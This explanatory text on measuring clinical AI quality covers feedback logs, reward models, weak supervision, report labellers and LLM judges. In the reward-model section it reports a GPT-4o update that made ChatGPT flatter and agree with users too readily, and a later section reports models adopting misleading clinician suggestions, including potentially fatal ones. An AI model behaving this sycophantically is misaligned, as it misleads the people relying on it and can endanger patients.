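The people who give feedback are not typical of those who use the system. Unell and colleagues found that residents used the health-record assistant often but rarely rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more readily. Different groups also judged it differently. In the cardiology department, physicians rejected nine of the ten answers they rated, and nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. The combined rejection rate was 20%. With the AI unchanged and each group rejecting the same share of answers, the combined rate would have been 46% if both groups had rated equal numbers.

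A thumbs-down doesn't always mean that the answer was wrong. Some of the negative ratings in *ClinQueryAgent* came from a practice manager who had asked the agent to edit a user's account, which it couldn't do at the time. In cardiology, the physicians who gave reasons complained about false information and missing details, but nurse practitioners may have needed less detail.

Unell and colleagues used this variation to train a model that predicts, before the assistant answers, whether the user will reject the answer. Adding the user's role, the department and the choice of language model to the text of the question raised the AUC from about 0.62 to 0.72. The hospital could use such predictions to decide which answers need an extra check. When set to flag the fewest answers, the model flagged 25 of the 427 test answers. Users had rejected 22 of these, but the model missed the other 146 rejections.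 At the opposite extreme, it caught 167 of the 168 rejections but flagged 415 of the 427 answers, which is hardly better than checking everything.

Response rates should be much higher when accepting or rejecting is part of the task. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists accepted or rejected AI suggestions as they wrote their reports. They accepted 59% overall, but their individual rates were 68%, 66% and 41%. A gap that large probably reflects the radiologists' habits as well as the AI's mistakes.

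### Edits to drafts

A clinician who corrects a draft gives more information than one who clicks a thumbs-down, because software can compare the draft with the signed version. An auditor can use the amount of editing as a measure of quality, and a developer can use the signed version as an example of what the model should have written. The vendor of the scribe at UC Davis calculated the share of each note that the physician kept:

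share kept = 1 − (words added, replaced or deleted / words in the final note)

Physicians changed a median of 9% of each note in the 960 notes for which Taylor and colleagues had data, equivalent to changing 18 words to produce a 200-word note. They left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' average change ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

The formula gives every word the same weight. One scribe draft reported electrocardiogram results as those of an echocardiogram, a different test, and correcting that takes one word. A harmless preference for shorter messages can produce a much larger edit. In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the AI drafted 103 words to a patient with knee and elbow pain, and the physician sent 59.

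*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 users of a commercial scribe about why they edit its drafts. Seventeen mentioned correcting factual errors, but more mentioned adding detail for their specialty (25), meeting billing and legal requirements (25) and making the note read professionally (26). One doctor had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed. These counts don't measure how often clinicians made each kind of edit, but they are a good reason not to treat every edit as the correction of an error.

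Edits can also add facts that were not available to the AI, such as a recent laboratory result or something a relative told the doctor outside the consultation. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 scribe-drafted notes that clinicians had edited, and estimated that more than 45% contained at least one such addition. A model trained to reproduce the edited notes would learn to make up information that was not in its input, including laboratory results.

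Real edits are not publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues tested this with simulated ones. Three small language models drafted hospital discharge summaries from patients' earlier notes. A larger model then edited the drafts to match the summaries clinicians had written. The researchers trained each small model once on all the edits and once on a filtered set that excluded clinical changes the earlier notes didn't support.

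Training on all the edits made the summaries more like the clinicians', but less faithful to the notes. For one model, a measure of overlap in clinical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while its accuracy score, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 3.39 to 1.94. Training on the filtered edits kept much of the gain in similarity and avoided most of the loss in faithfulness. Nurse practitioners compared the summaries for ten patients. For eight of them, they judged the original model's summary better supported by the notes than the summary from the model trained on all the edits. For nine, the summary from the model trained on filtered edits was as good as the original model's or better.

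Several of the researchers work for Abridge, which sells a scribe. The simulated edits may not resemble those doctors make under time pressure. The filter was another language model. For one of the three models, it agreed with clinicians in 78% of the checked cases about whether the notes supported an edit. Nurse practitioners spent 75 hours checking the data and results, at 18 to 20 minutes per judgement. Edits cost almost nothing to collect, but a hospital would still have to pay experts to find out whether they are good labels.

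A draft that a clinician leaves unedited may still be wrong, because the clinician may not have read it carefully. Biro and colleagues tested this in a 2025 simulation. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the participants failed to deal with the errors adequately. A log that counted unedited drafts as correct would often have recorded the faulty drafts as correct.

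Edits are probably worst at revealing omissions, which the review *For the record* notes can be particularly hard to spot because the clinician has to recognise something that isn't there. Omissions were also the most common error in the UC Davis pilot, where the survey asked about them directly. The same review cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians' corrections are therefore a rich source of information about the AI's errors, but unedited text is only weak evidence of accuracy.

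### Overridden alarms

The software logs what the clinician does after each alarm, and labels the alarm "true" if she acts on it and "false" if she dismisses it. This would be a convenient way to estimate how many of the bleed detector's alarms are wrong.

Doctors dismiss correct alarms too, so counting every disagreement as an AI error can overstate the number of errors. In the cancer trial, physicians disagreed with the notification in 44 of their 254 responses, but researchers who reviewed these cases by hand found only one clear false positive. In 27, the scans showed a mixed response to treatment or progression that was slow or uncertain. In three, the patient was too ill to start a new treatment, so the AI may have been right about the cancer and wrong only about what would happen next.

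Workload can have the same effect. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about a real brain-bleed detector, discusses evidence that repeated false alerts tire and desensitise users. In the example hospital, 46% of the alarms are false. A radiologist who has dismissed several false alarms in a row might dismiss a real bleed, and the log would record the detector's correct alarm as a mistake. If developers retrain the detector on that log, it will learn to ignore similar bleeds.

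Clinicians can be wrong when they overrule an AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 assessments. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33. Labels taken from their final answers after a rejection would therefore have been wrong 68% of the time. This proportion would be lower with a weaker AI or more experienced clinicians. Professors of otology, for example, were right in 11 of their 26 rejections.

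### Preferences and reward models

Choosing the better of two summaries is often easier than scoring either one. In a pairwise preference, a clinician sees two outputs for the same patient and picks one. An edited draft can also provide a pair, if developers assume that the signed version is better than the original.

Developers can use many such comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives any single output a score. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. If summaries A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the probability that a clinician prefers A is

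P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Suppose A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.4. The difference is 1, and e^−1 is 0.37, so the probability is 1 / 1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

The scores start as guesses, and training adjusts them to make the clinicians' choices more probable. Each comparison has a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the summary the clinician chose. If she chose A in the example, the penalty is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If she chose B, the penalty is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training raises B's score and lowers A's. After thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score summaries that no clinician has read, and developers can train a language model to produce summaries that score well.

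The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the result. A higher score means that clinicians would probably prefer that summary to another. An auditor can't use the scores to work out how many summaries are safe, since both summaries in a pair may omit the same bleed. Clinicians also want different things, as the cardiology ratings showed, so a single score for everyone will favour whichever group supplied more comparisons. Jeong and colleagues found that a reward model trained on pairs made from edits could learn to prefer summaries with unsupported facts.

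*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) recounts how a 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said one cause was an additional reward signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A clinical model trained on doctors' approval could similarly learn to agree with doctors too readily.

### Gaze

Radiologists also provide information through where they look, without having to click anything. An eye tracker records the position and length of each fixation, a moment when the eyes rest on one spot. In *Observational Supervision for Medical Image Classification using Gaze Data* (2021), Saab, Hooper and colleagues used this data to train image models for tasks that included finding collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and tumours on brain MRI. They turned the pattern of fixations into features and combined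 these into rough labels. Models trained only on the gaze labels came within five AUC points of models trained on ordinary expert labels. When expert labels were available, training the model to predict gaze as well improved its performance.

This was an early demonstration that watching experts can partly replace asking them for labels. But gaze is ambiguous, because a long look at one spot could mean that the radiologist has found a bleed or is ruling one out. If she looks straight at a bleed and doesn't recognise it, the scan may be labelled normal. The hospital would also need eye trackers at its workstations, whereas it can log clicks and edits with software alone.

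### When clinicians' input changes the AI's answer

Some clinical language models receive a doctor's opinion before they answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how good and bad opinions affect the answers. The study used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models, and ran each case 20 times per condition. A model first received the case alone, then with either an expert's list of possible diagnoses that included the right one or a misleading list that omitted it and recommended poor next steps. The model's instructions were to analyse the case independently.

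Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and every configuration improved. Misleading input lowered it by 5.4 points, and the fall was significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. Part of the gain probably came from copying, because the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis. The models copied dangerous suggestions too. Clinicians had rated some of the misleading next steps as potentially fatal, and GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these in at least one run.

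Models that accepted good corrections often accepted bad ones as well. GPT-4o switched every time a clinician argued for the right diagnosis after it had chosen a wrong one, and 97% of the time when it had been right and the clinician argued for a plausible alternative. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on accepted only about 27% of the good corrections and 6% to 7% of the bad ones. Newer models may behave differently, but a developer can't assume that a model is safer because it readily accepts corrections.

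The experiment tested input during a conversation, not training on feedback, so it doesn't show that a model trained on clinicians' corrections would become less safe. But it does point to a problem with feedback logs. In a sample of 58 cases from the earlier trial *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI's output contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it went second. If a doctor clicks "agree" on a second opinion that repeats her own first opinion, her click provides almost no evidence about the AI. Sometimes the AI's answer also shapes the doctor's judgement of it.

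Lopez and colleagues found fairly simple remedies. Adding a statement that the clinician was unsure of her reasoning recovered most or all of the lost accuracy in the three models they tried it on, without losing the benefit of good input. Keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of a model's 20 runs reduced the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% and kept 73.1% of the helpful ones.

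### Making the feedback more reliable

Asking clinicians better questions can address many of these objections. A radiologist who dismisses an alarm could choose from a short list of reasons, such as "no bleed present", "bleed already known" or "no time to check". Only the first would count as a false alarm. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists asked for buttons within their normal workflow to mark an output as wrong and show where the error is, with an optional comment. They particularly wanted to report recurring mistakes, such as a chest X-ray system flagging nipple shadows. However, every extra question takes time, and the response rates above suggest that clinicians would not answer a long form.

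*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* distinguishes clinicians who agree with an AI because its plan matches one they had already made from those who adopt its plan without having made their own. The first kind of agreement is much better evidence that the AI is right. The software could tell the two apart by recording the clinician's view before it displays the AI's, at least for a sample of cases.

Better questions don't help with people who never respond. For them, the hospital needs to follow up a random sample. Suppose radiologists click on only 415 of the detector's 4,150 alarms, mostly when one annoys them, and correctly mark 249 as false. The clicks alone suggest that 60% of alarms are false. The hospital then picks 200 of the other 3,735 alarms at random, has two radiologists reread them, and finds that 88, or 44%, are false. The estimate for all the alarms becomes

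(249 + 0.44 × 3,735) / 4,150 = 46%

which matches the true rate in this example. The follow-up takes 20 of the hospital's 100 expert hours.

The hospital cannot use the clicks or the follow-up to find the 250 bleeds that the detector missed. The radiologists' written reports probably mention most of them, but the hospital would need a way to extract these mentions from tens of thousands of pages of text.

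## Deriving labels from rules, reports and partial knowledge

A radiologist who reads a scan for an audit produces one label. If she instead writes a rule, such as "count the scan as a bleed if the report's conclusion contains 'subdural haematoma'", a computer can apply it to 50,000 reports in seconds. This is *weak supervision*, which produces many imperfect labels from rules, existing records or partial knowledge instead of asking an expert about every case. The expert spends her time writing the rule, so labelling more scans adds little to the cost. If the hospital changes its definition of a bleed, she can edit the rule and run it again, whereas hand-labelled scans would have to be reread.

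But every rule makes mistakes. This one misses a report that describes "blood along the left convexity" and wrongly counts one saying that a subdural haematoma has resolved. More rules would cover more wordings, but they would sometimes contradict each other, and the radiologist would have to decide which to trust. She could check each rule against hand-labelled cases, but the rules were meant to avoid hand-labelling.

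### Letting the rules vote

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, proposed a way to combine conflicting rules without hand labels. They call each rule a *labelling function*: a small program that looks at a case and votes yes, votes no or abstains. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, turned the idea into software with three steps:

1. **Write.** Experts write labelling functions, which can search for phrases, look things up in a database or run an existing model.
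2. **Combine.** A *label model* estimates how accurate each function is from how often the functions agree, then converts their votes on each case into a probability.
3. **Train.** Developers train an ordinary model on these probabilities.

The third step lets the final model handle cases that no rule covers. In one test, the task was to find sentences in which a chemical causes a disease. None of the 33 rules gave a label to a sentence about myasthenia gravis appearing after a patient received magnesium, but the final model, a trained network, classified it correctly.

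The second step is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose three rules have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and make their mistakes independently. On one report, they vote yes, yes and no. If the report describes a bleed, the first two rules are right and the third is wrong. If it doesn't, the first two are wrong and the third is right. The probabilities of seeing these votes are

- with a bleed: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252
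- without a bleed: 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.018

If bleeds and normal scans are equally common, the probability of a bleed is 0.252 / (0.252 + 0.018) = 0.93. In training, this case counts as 93% a bleed and 7% a normal scan.

The simplest model in *Data Programming* assumes even odds, but only 5% of the hospital's scans show a bleed. Weighting the two figures by 0.05 and 0.95 gives 0.0126 and 0.0171, and the probability of a bleed falls to 42%, so the same three votes now make a normal scan more likely. The label model therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how common the finding is, and rules for a rare finding have to be much more accurate on normal cases than these three are.

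### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

The calculation above took the rules' accuracies as known, but the label model can estimate them from the votes alone. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that requires only three rules and calculating a square root.

Code a yes vote as +1 and a no vote as −1, and multiply two rules' votes on the same report. The product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Averaged over thousands of reports, the products for the three rules are:

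- rules 1 and 2: 0.32 (they agree on 66% of reports)
- rules 1 and 3: 0.16 (58%)
- rules 2 and 3: 0.08 (54%)

Now let *a* be the average of a rule's vote multiplied by the true answer. A rule that is right 90% of the time has *a* = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and in general *a* = 2 × accuracy − 1. Nobody knows the true answers, but they cancel out when two rules are multiplied together, because +1 and −1 both have a square of 1. If the rules make mistakes independently, the average product for any pair is simply the product of their two values of *a*:

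*a*₁*a*₂ = 0.32, *a*₁*a*₃ = 0.16, *a*₂*a*₃ = 0.08

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves *a*₁²:

*a*₁ = √(0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08) = √0.64 = 0.8

The first rule's accuracy is therefore (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9. The same steps give 0.7 and 0.6 for the others. The square root could also be −0.8, because three rules that were usually wrong would agree just as often. The method therefore has to assume that the rules are better than chance on average.

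Independence is the more fragile assumption. Suppose the second rule is a copy of the third, which has an accuracy of 60%. The copies always agree, so their average product is 1, and each has an average product of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 with the first rule. The formula now gives √(0.16 × 0.16 / 1) = 0.16 for the first rule, an accuracy of 58%. For each copy it gives √(0.16 × 1 / 0.16) = 1, an accuracy of 100%. The label model would give full weight to the two poor rules and almost none to the good one. Ratner and colleagues give a worse case with ten rules. Five are identical and no better than a coin toss, and five are independent and 99% accurate. A model that assumes independence estimates the accuracy of the first five at 100% and that of the other five at 50%.

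Near-duplicate rules are common. One rule might search for "haemorrhage" in the findings and another in the conclusion, and the same phrasing would cause errors in both. Users can specify which rules are related in the label model, and Snorkel can also look for related rules in the votes. The votes alone can't always show whether rules are related, because two rules that nearly always agree might share their mistakes or might both be very accurate.

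Compared with seven hours of hand labelling, writing rules let experts in Snorkel's user study build models 2.8 times as fast, and the models performed 45.5% better on average. The participants were looking for married couples mentioned in text, which is easier to write rules for than a scan. Across four public collections of text and images and two projects with US government agencies, models trained with Snorkel performed within an average of 3.6% of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. Estimating the rules' accuracies was worthwhile only in some tasks. It made the labels 7 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority vote on a radiology task, but only 0.1 points more accurate on a chemistry task.

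Snorkel's users trained their models on weak labels but still needed a small set of expert, hand-labelled examples to test them. This division is sensible, because scattered errors in weak labels do less harm in training than they would if a hospital used those labels to audit a detector.

### Correcting the label model with a few expert labels

A few expert labels can repair a label model that trusts the wrong rules. Biegel, El-Khatib and colleagues (2021), in *Active WeaSuL*, combine weak supervision with active learning to do this. Their method first groups cases by how the rules voted. Three rules that each vote yes or no can produce eight patterns, and the label model gives every case with the same pattern the same probability. An expert then labels one case at a time, and the method adds a penalty to the label model's training:

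penalty = α × Σ (label model's probability − expert's answer)²

The sum covers the cases the expert has labelled, with yes as 1 and no as 0, and α sets the weight of her answers. Reducing the penalty changes how the model weighs the rules, so one expert label can alter the labels of thousands of other cases. An earlier method corrected the votes only on the case the expert had looked at, and learned much more slowly.

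The expert's next case comes from the pattern where she and the label model disagree most. Biegel and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

where *p* is the label model's probability and *q* is the share of yes answers from the expert. Suppose the label model gives yes-yes-no reports a 0.93 probability of a bleed, but the expert has read two of them and found a bleed in one. Then *q* is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.44. For a pattern with *p* = 0.60 and *q* = 0.5, it is only 0.02. The expert should therefore read another yes-yes-no report.

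One test was to tell whether one object in a photograph was sitting on another. Active WeaSuL reached an F1 score of 0.58 after seven expert labels, while ordinary active learning needed 66 and the earlier combined method needed 77. (F1 combines the share of a method's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Active WeaSuL's clearest gains came with up to about 60 labels, and active learning eventually overtook it. The test data were artificial points, photographs and YouTube comments, so the size of any clinical saving is unknown. A hospital with time for 1,000 labels would probably gain less from this method than one with time for 30.

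### Reading labels out of radiology reports

The most widely used weak labels in medicine come from radiology reports. The CheXpert labeller uses hand-written language rules to search a chest X-ray report for 14 observations, such as fluid in the lungs. It marks each one as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report doesn't mention it. Much of the difficulty is in interpreting the words around a finding, since "no evidence of oedema" and "possible oedema" both contain "oedema". The labeller produced the labels for two public collections with about 600,000 images in total.

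CheXbert, the successor to CheXpert, replaced the rules with a neural network. Its developers trained the network on the output of an existing rule-based labeller, then improved it with a small set of expert labels. Abdullah and Kim (2025), in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, compared CheXpert and CheXbert with a small language model they had trained for the task. On 687 reports labelled by two radiologists, the average F1 scores were 0.886 for CheXpert, 0.905 for CheXbert and 0.901 for the language model. The language model was significantly better than CheXpert but not significantly different from CheXbert.

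Larger language models can label reports without special training, which helps a hospital that has nobody to write 14 sets of rules. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to read reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow or thumb and fill in a form with 25 to 29 findings for each. It filled in 98.6% of 61,488 entries correctly. But because each report had so many entries, between 14% and 29% of reports contained at least one mistake, depending on the body part and the hospital. GPT-4o was also poor at recognising uncertainty, detecting it in 147 of the 238 reports where people checking the forms found an uncertain finding.

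*Who labels best?*, a Heidelberg study by Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), tested radiologists, rules and language models on the same reports. The team collected 2,923 CT reports on suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, from 14 hospitals that shared one template. The template had 14 fields, including whether there was a clot, where it was and whether the heart was under strain. Radiologists could edit the text after filling in the template, so some entries no longer matched any permitted answer.

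The team tried four ways of turning the reports into a table. Eight radiologists divided the reports among themselves and chose answers from menus. A rule-based program accepted only exact matches and flagged everything else. Each of 22 language models processed every report in full. In a hybrid workflow, the rules ran first and a language model handled only the fields they flagged. The rules flagged at least one field in 420 reports, so only those reports, 14% of the total, went to a language model.

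On individual fields, the rules had an F1 of 0.81, the radiologists 0.92, the two best language models 0.98 and the typical hybrid 0.99. One of the two best models, Falcon3-10b, ran on a workstation inside the hospital, so no patient data had to leave the site. A companion paper, *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026), gives the costs and applies a stricter test, which counts a report as correct only if all 14 fields are right. The language-model and hybrid figures are averages over the 22 models.

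| Workflow | Reports fully correct | Time for 2,923 reports | Direct cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 95.0% | 32.8 hours | €1,229.50 |
| Rules only | 91.3% | 0.8 seconds | Not measured |
| Language model only | 85.1% | 12.4 hours | €2.60 |
| Rules, then language model | 98.5% | 1.8 hours | €0.40 |

The language models used on their own varied very widely around their average. The smallest got 54.3% of reports fully right, and GPT-4.1-mini got 96.1%, about the same as the radiologists. The hybrid depended much less on the choice of model because the rules had already handled most of the labeling. The costs exclude the time people spent writing and maintaining the rules, so a hospital with only a few hundred reports might not save anything.

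The comparison also favours workflows that contain the rules, as Fink and colleagues acknowledge. Two radiologists checked the 769 fields that the rules had flagged, but the reference standard used the rules' output for the other 40,000 or so. If that output was wrong, the hybrid got credit for the error and a radiologist who read the field correctly was marked wrong. The team looked for such hidden errors in 400 fields and found none, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. The hybrid beat the radiologists by only 0.3 percentage points on individual fields (99.8% against 99.5%), so hidden errors could account for that gap, but the saving in time is far too large for them to explain.

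The hybrid's most common error was giving a definite answer when the report was too ambiguous to support one. GPT-4o had much the same problem in the X-ray study, where it missed uncertainties. In an audit, this error would turn "a tiny bleed cannot be excluded" into a plain yes or no. Newer models may do better, but a hospital should check a labeller on vaguely worded reports in particular. If its head CT reports are free text, the hospital should also expect less from exact-match rules. Fink and colleagues suggest that a language model is the better starting point for such reports.

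### Auditing a detector against the reports

Once every scan has a label from its report, the hospital can audit the detector by comparing its answers with those labels and listing the bleeds it didn't flag.

Suppose for now that the radiologists' reports mention all 2,500 bleeds. The labeller correctly identifies 2,400 of them and wrongly labels 190 of the 47,500 normal reports as bleeds. As before, the detector catches 90% of bleeds and flags 4% of normal scans, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's. Of the 2,590 scans labelled as bleeds, the detector flags 2,160 that have a bleed and about eight that don't. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 2,168 / 2,590, or 84%, even though the labeller was wrong on fewer than 1% of reports.

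The hospital can correct most of this with little work, because the harmful labelling errors are concentrated in the 422 scans that have a bleed in the report label but no alarm from the detector. A person who spends 40 seconds on each of these reports, about the time a radiologist took in Heidelberg, would find in less than five hours that 182 of them don't describe a bleed. The other 240 do, so the estimate becomes 2,168 / (2,168 + 240) = 90%. Two radiologists could then reread the 240 images in a combined 24 hours to see what kinds of bleed the detector misses. The whole audit would take 29 of the hospital's 100 expert hours.

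The hospital could also repeat the comparison every month. If a new scanner made the detector miss more bleeds, the hospital would see more scans with a bleed in the report but no alarm, without planning a new study.

Fink and colleagues name registries as one use for such labels. The American College of Radiology has one, Assess-AI, for monitoring imaging AI. Pooling report-based comparisons from many hospitals would help most with rare findings, and could show whether a detector's performance had declined everywhere or only at one site. However, the labeller would need to be checked at each hospital, because the Heidelberg results come from one template in one regional network. A labeller that misread another hospital's style of report would make that hospital's detector look worse than it was.

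### What was written and what was true

A radiologist's report may describe the patient's head incorrectly. The accuracy figures for the report labellers above all measure agreement with the report's text, so a labeller could be 100% accurate and still copy every mistake the radiologist made.

How much the bleeds missing from reports distort an audit depends on whether the detector and the radiologist miss the same ones. Suppose the labeller is perfect, but the reports leave out 100 of the 2,500 bleeds, and the detector catches 2,250 of the 2,500, a sensitivity of 90%. If it catches 90 of the 100 unreported bleeds, it has caught 2,160 of the 2,400 reported ones, and the audit correctly gives 90%. If the unreported bleeds are faint and also hard for the detector, it might catch only 20 of them. It has then caught 2,230 of the 2,400 reported bleeds, and the audit gives 93%. The second case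 is more plausible, because faint bleeds are hard for both the radiologist and the detector, so audits against reports will tend to overstate the detector's sensitivity. The overstatement is larger if the radiologist saw the AI's answer before writing the report.

Rereading a sample of the alarms that the report appears to contradict would reveal the 20 bleeds that only the detector found. The 80 that both the detector and the report missed are much harder to find, because they make up fewer than two in every 1,000 of the scans with no bleed flagged or reported. Sometimes a patient's later scans show whether a finding was real. Kreutzer and colleagues used follow-up imaging to check every finding that had been reported as uncertain, but not those that the radiologist had reported with confidence, so confident mistakes stayed in their reference standard.

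A report can also omit something the radiologist saw. Radiologists almost always mention a fresh bleed, but they may leave out mild swelling around a broken collarbone. In Kreutzer and colleagues' study, an image model trained on report labels ranked collarbone fractures very well, with an AUC of 0.95, but its AUC for swelling or bruising was only 0.59, which is close to guessing. The test included only 12 positive cases of swelling, so the result is uncertain, but patchy reporting would produce the same pattern. Omissions are a particular problem after a change of definition. If radiologists used to leave tiny bleeds out of their reports, no new rule can find them in the old text.

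A routine radiology report already contains a qualified expert's reading, made with the patient's history at hand. For major findings that radiologists always mention, labels taken from these reports should be roughly as good as those of a single reader in an audit. The hospital can use the hours it saves for second readings of cases where the report and the detector disagree, plus a random sample of cases where they agree.

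### When a specialist can only rule answers out

When an AI system chooses among diagnoses from many specialties, there may be no single doctor who can say which answer is right. A cardiologist may still be confident that the problem isn't in the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such partial answers.

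Suppose each case has five possible answers, each belonging to a different specialty. The hospital picks one of the five specialists at random and asks whether the case is in her field. If she says yes, the case gets an ordinary label; otherwise it gets a *complementary label*, which rules out one answer and leaves four.

The AI's accuracy follows from how often it gives an answer that the specialist has ruled out. When the AI is right, this never happens. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the four wrong answers, and there is a one-in-four chance that this is the one the specialist ruled out. If the AI is wrong on 20% of cases, it will therefore hit a ruled-out answer on 5% of them. Working backwards, with *K* possible answers and *q* as the share of cases in which the AI avoids the ruled-out answer,

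accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With *K* = 5 and *q* = 0.95, the accuracy is 4 × 0.95 − 3 = 0.80. The random choice of specialist is essential because if the hospital always asked the cardiologist, she would only ever rule out heart disease, and the audit would show nothing about how the AI confuses the other four fields.

Each "no" answer carries less information than a full label. To get an equally precise estimate, the hospital needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/accuracy complementary labels for every ordinary one. In the example, that is 1 + 3/0.8 = 4.75, so 475 complementary labels would replace 100 ordinary ones. The method is then worth using only if ruling out one field is nearly five times as quick as finding the right diagnosis, or if nobody can find the right diagnosis at all. The number of complementary labels needed rises with more possible answers and with a less accurate AI. Yin and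 colleagues also use the "yes" answers, by combining the estimates from the two kinds of label and giving more weight to the more precise one.

They tested the method on summaries of medical papers sorted by type of disease. They estimated a language model's accuracy at 70.4% using ordinary labels alone. The combined estimate was 69.7%, with a standard error about a quarter smaller. The researchers generated the specialists' answers from the known categories rather than asking doctors, so the answers contained no mistakes.

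Real specialists would make errors, and the formula magnifies them. Suppose that 2% of the "no" answers in the example are wrong because the specialist has ruled out the true diagnosis. In those cases the AI, which is right 80% of the time, will often choose the ruled-out answer and be counted as wrong. The share of all cases in which it chooses a ruled-out answer rises from 5% to 6.5%, and its estimated accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. Patients with two conditions would cause similar trouble, because the method assumes that each case has exactly one right answer. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for noisy and overlapping labels that might help, but they haven't yet tried them with clinicians.

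The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers. A hospital could use it to check an AI that sends referrals to one of five departments, but a two-page summary of a patient's history has no such list, and often there is no existing report to compare it with.

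## Using language models to grade clinical output

Software that counts matching words can't distinguish good discharge summaries from dangerous ones, because two good summaries of the same hospital stay may share few sentences, while a dangerous one may differ from a good one by a single missing drug. Somebody therefore has to check the summary against the patient's record. Jeong and colleagues' nurse practitioners needed 18 to 20 minutes per judgement. At that rate, 100 expert hours would cover about 300 summaries.

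An *LLM judge* is a large language model that scores the output of another AI system, usually against a written rubric. If a few dozen scored examples are enough to teach a model the physicians' standard, it can grade each of the thousands of remaining summaries in seconds. The hospital can also run the same judge on every new version of the summariser, whereas a new panel of physicians would bring its own standards, and a change in the average score might then come from the panel rather than the AI.

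Researchers have adopted the method quickly. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used it: seven from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Nearly all relied on instructions to a general-purpose model, and only ten trained the judge on examples of scoring.

### Setting up a judge

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, give a procedure for a new clinical task. Combined with the rechecking that Li and colleagues recommend, it has five steps:

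1. **Write the rubric.** Physicians decide what earns points. The Bond score, for example, rates a list of possible diagnoses from 0 to 5, and a 5 means that the correct diagnosis is on the list.
2. **Collect physician scores.** Two or more physicians score each of 50 to 100 outputs. Some of the outputs should be poor, even if developers have to get them from a weaker model, because a judge trained only on good answers learns little about bad ones.
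3. **Try a judge.** Developers give one or more models the rubric and have them score the same outputs. A hospital that can't send patient data outside needs a model that runs on its own computers.
4. **Test it on held-out cases.** Developers compare the judge's scores with the physicians', and with how well the physicians agree among themselves. They also check whether the judge favours long answers or answers from its own model family. If agreement is too low, they fine-tune the judge, which means training it further on the physicians' scores.
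5. **Recheck.** Developers repeat the test whenever the judge, the system it grades or the clinical guidelines change.

The held-out cases in step 4 must involve different patients from the training cases. Otherwise the judge could score well by reusing a patient's diagnosis from another answer about the same patient.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The rate of agreement with a physician is a poor test of a language model judge when most outputs are good, because two graders who each mark few errors will agree on most outputs by chance. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two senior radiologists independently checked 95,582 radiology reports for errors. They agreed on 97.9% of the reports, but each marked only about 5% as faulty. If each had marked 5% at random, they would still have agreed on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05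 = 90.5% of them.

Cohen's kappa (κ) removes this agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

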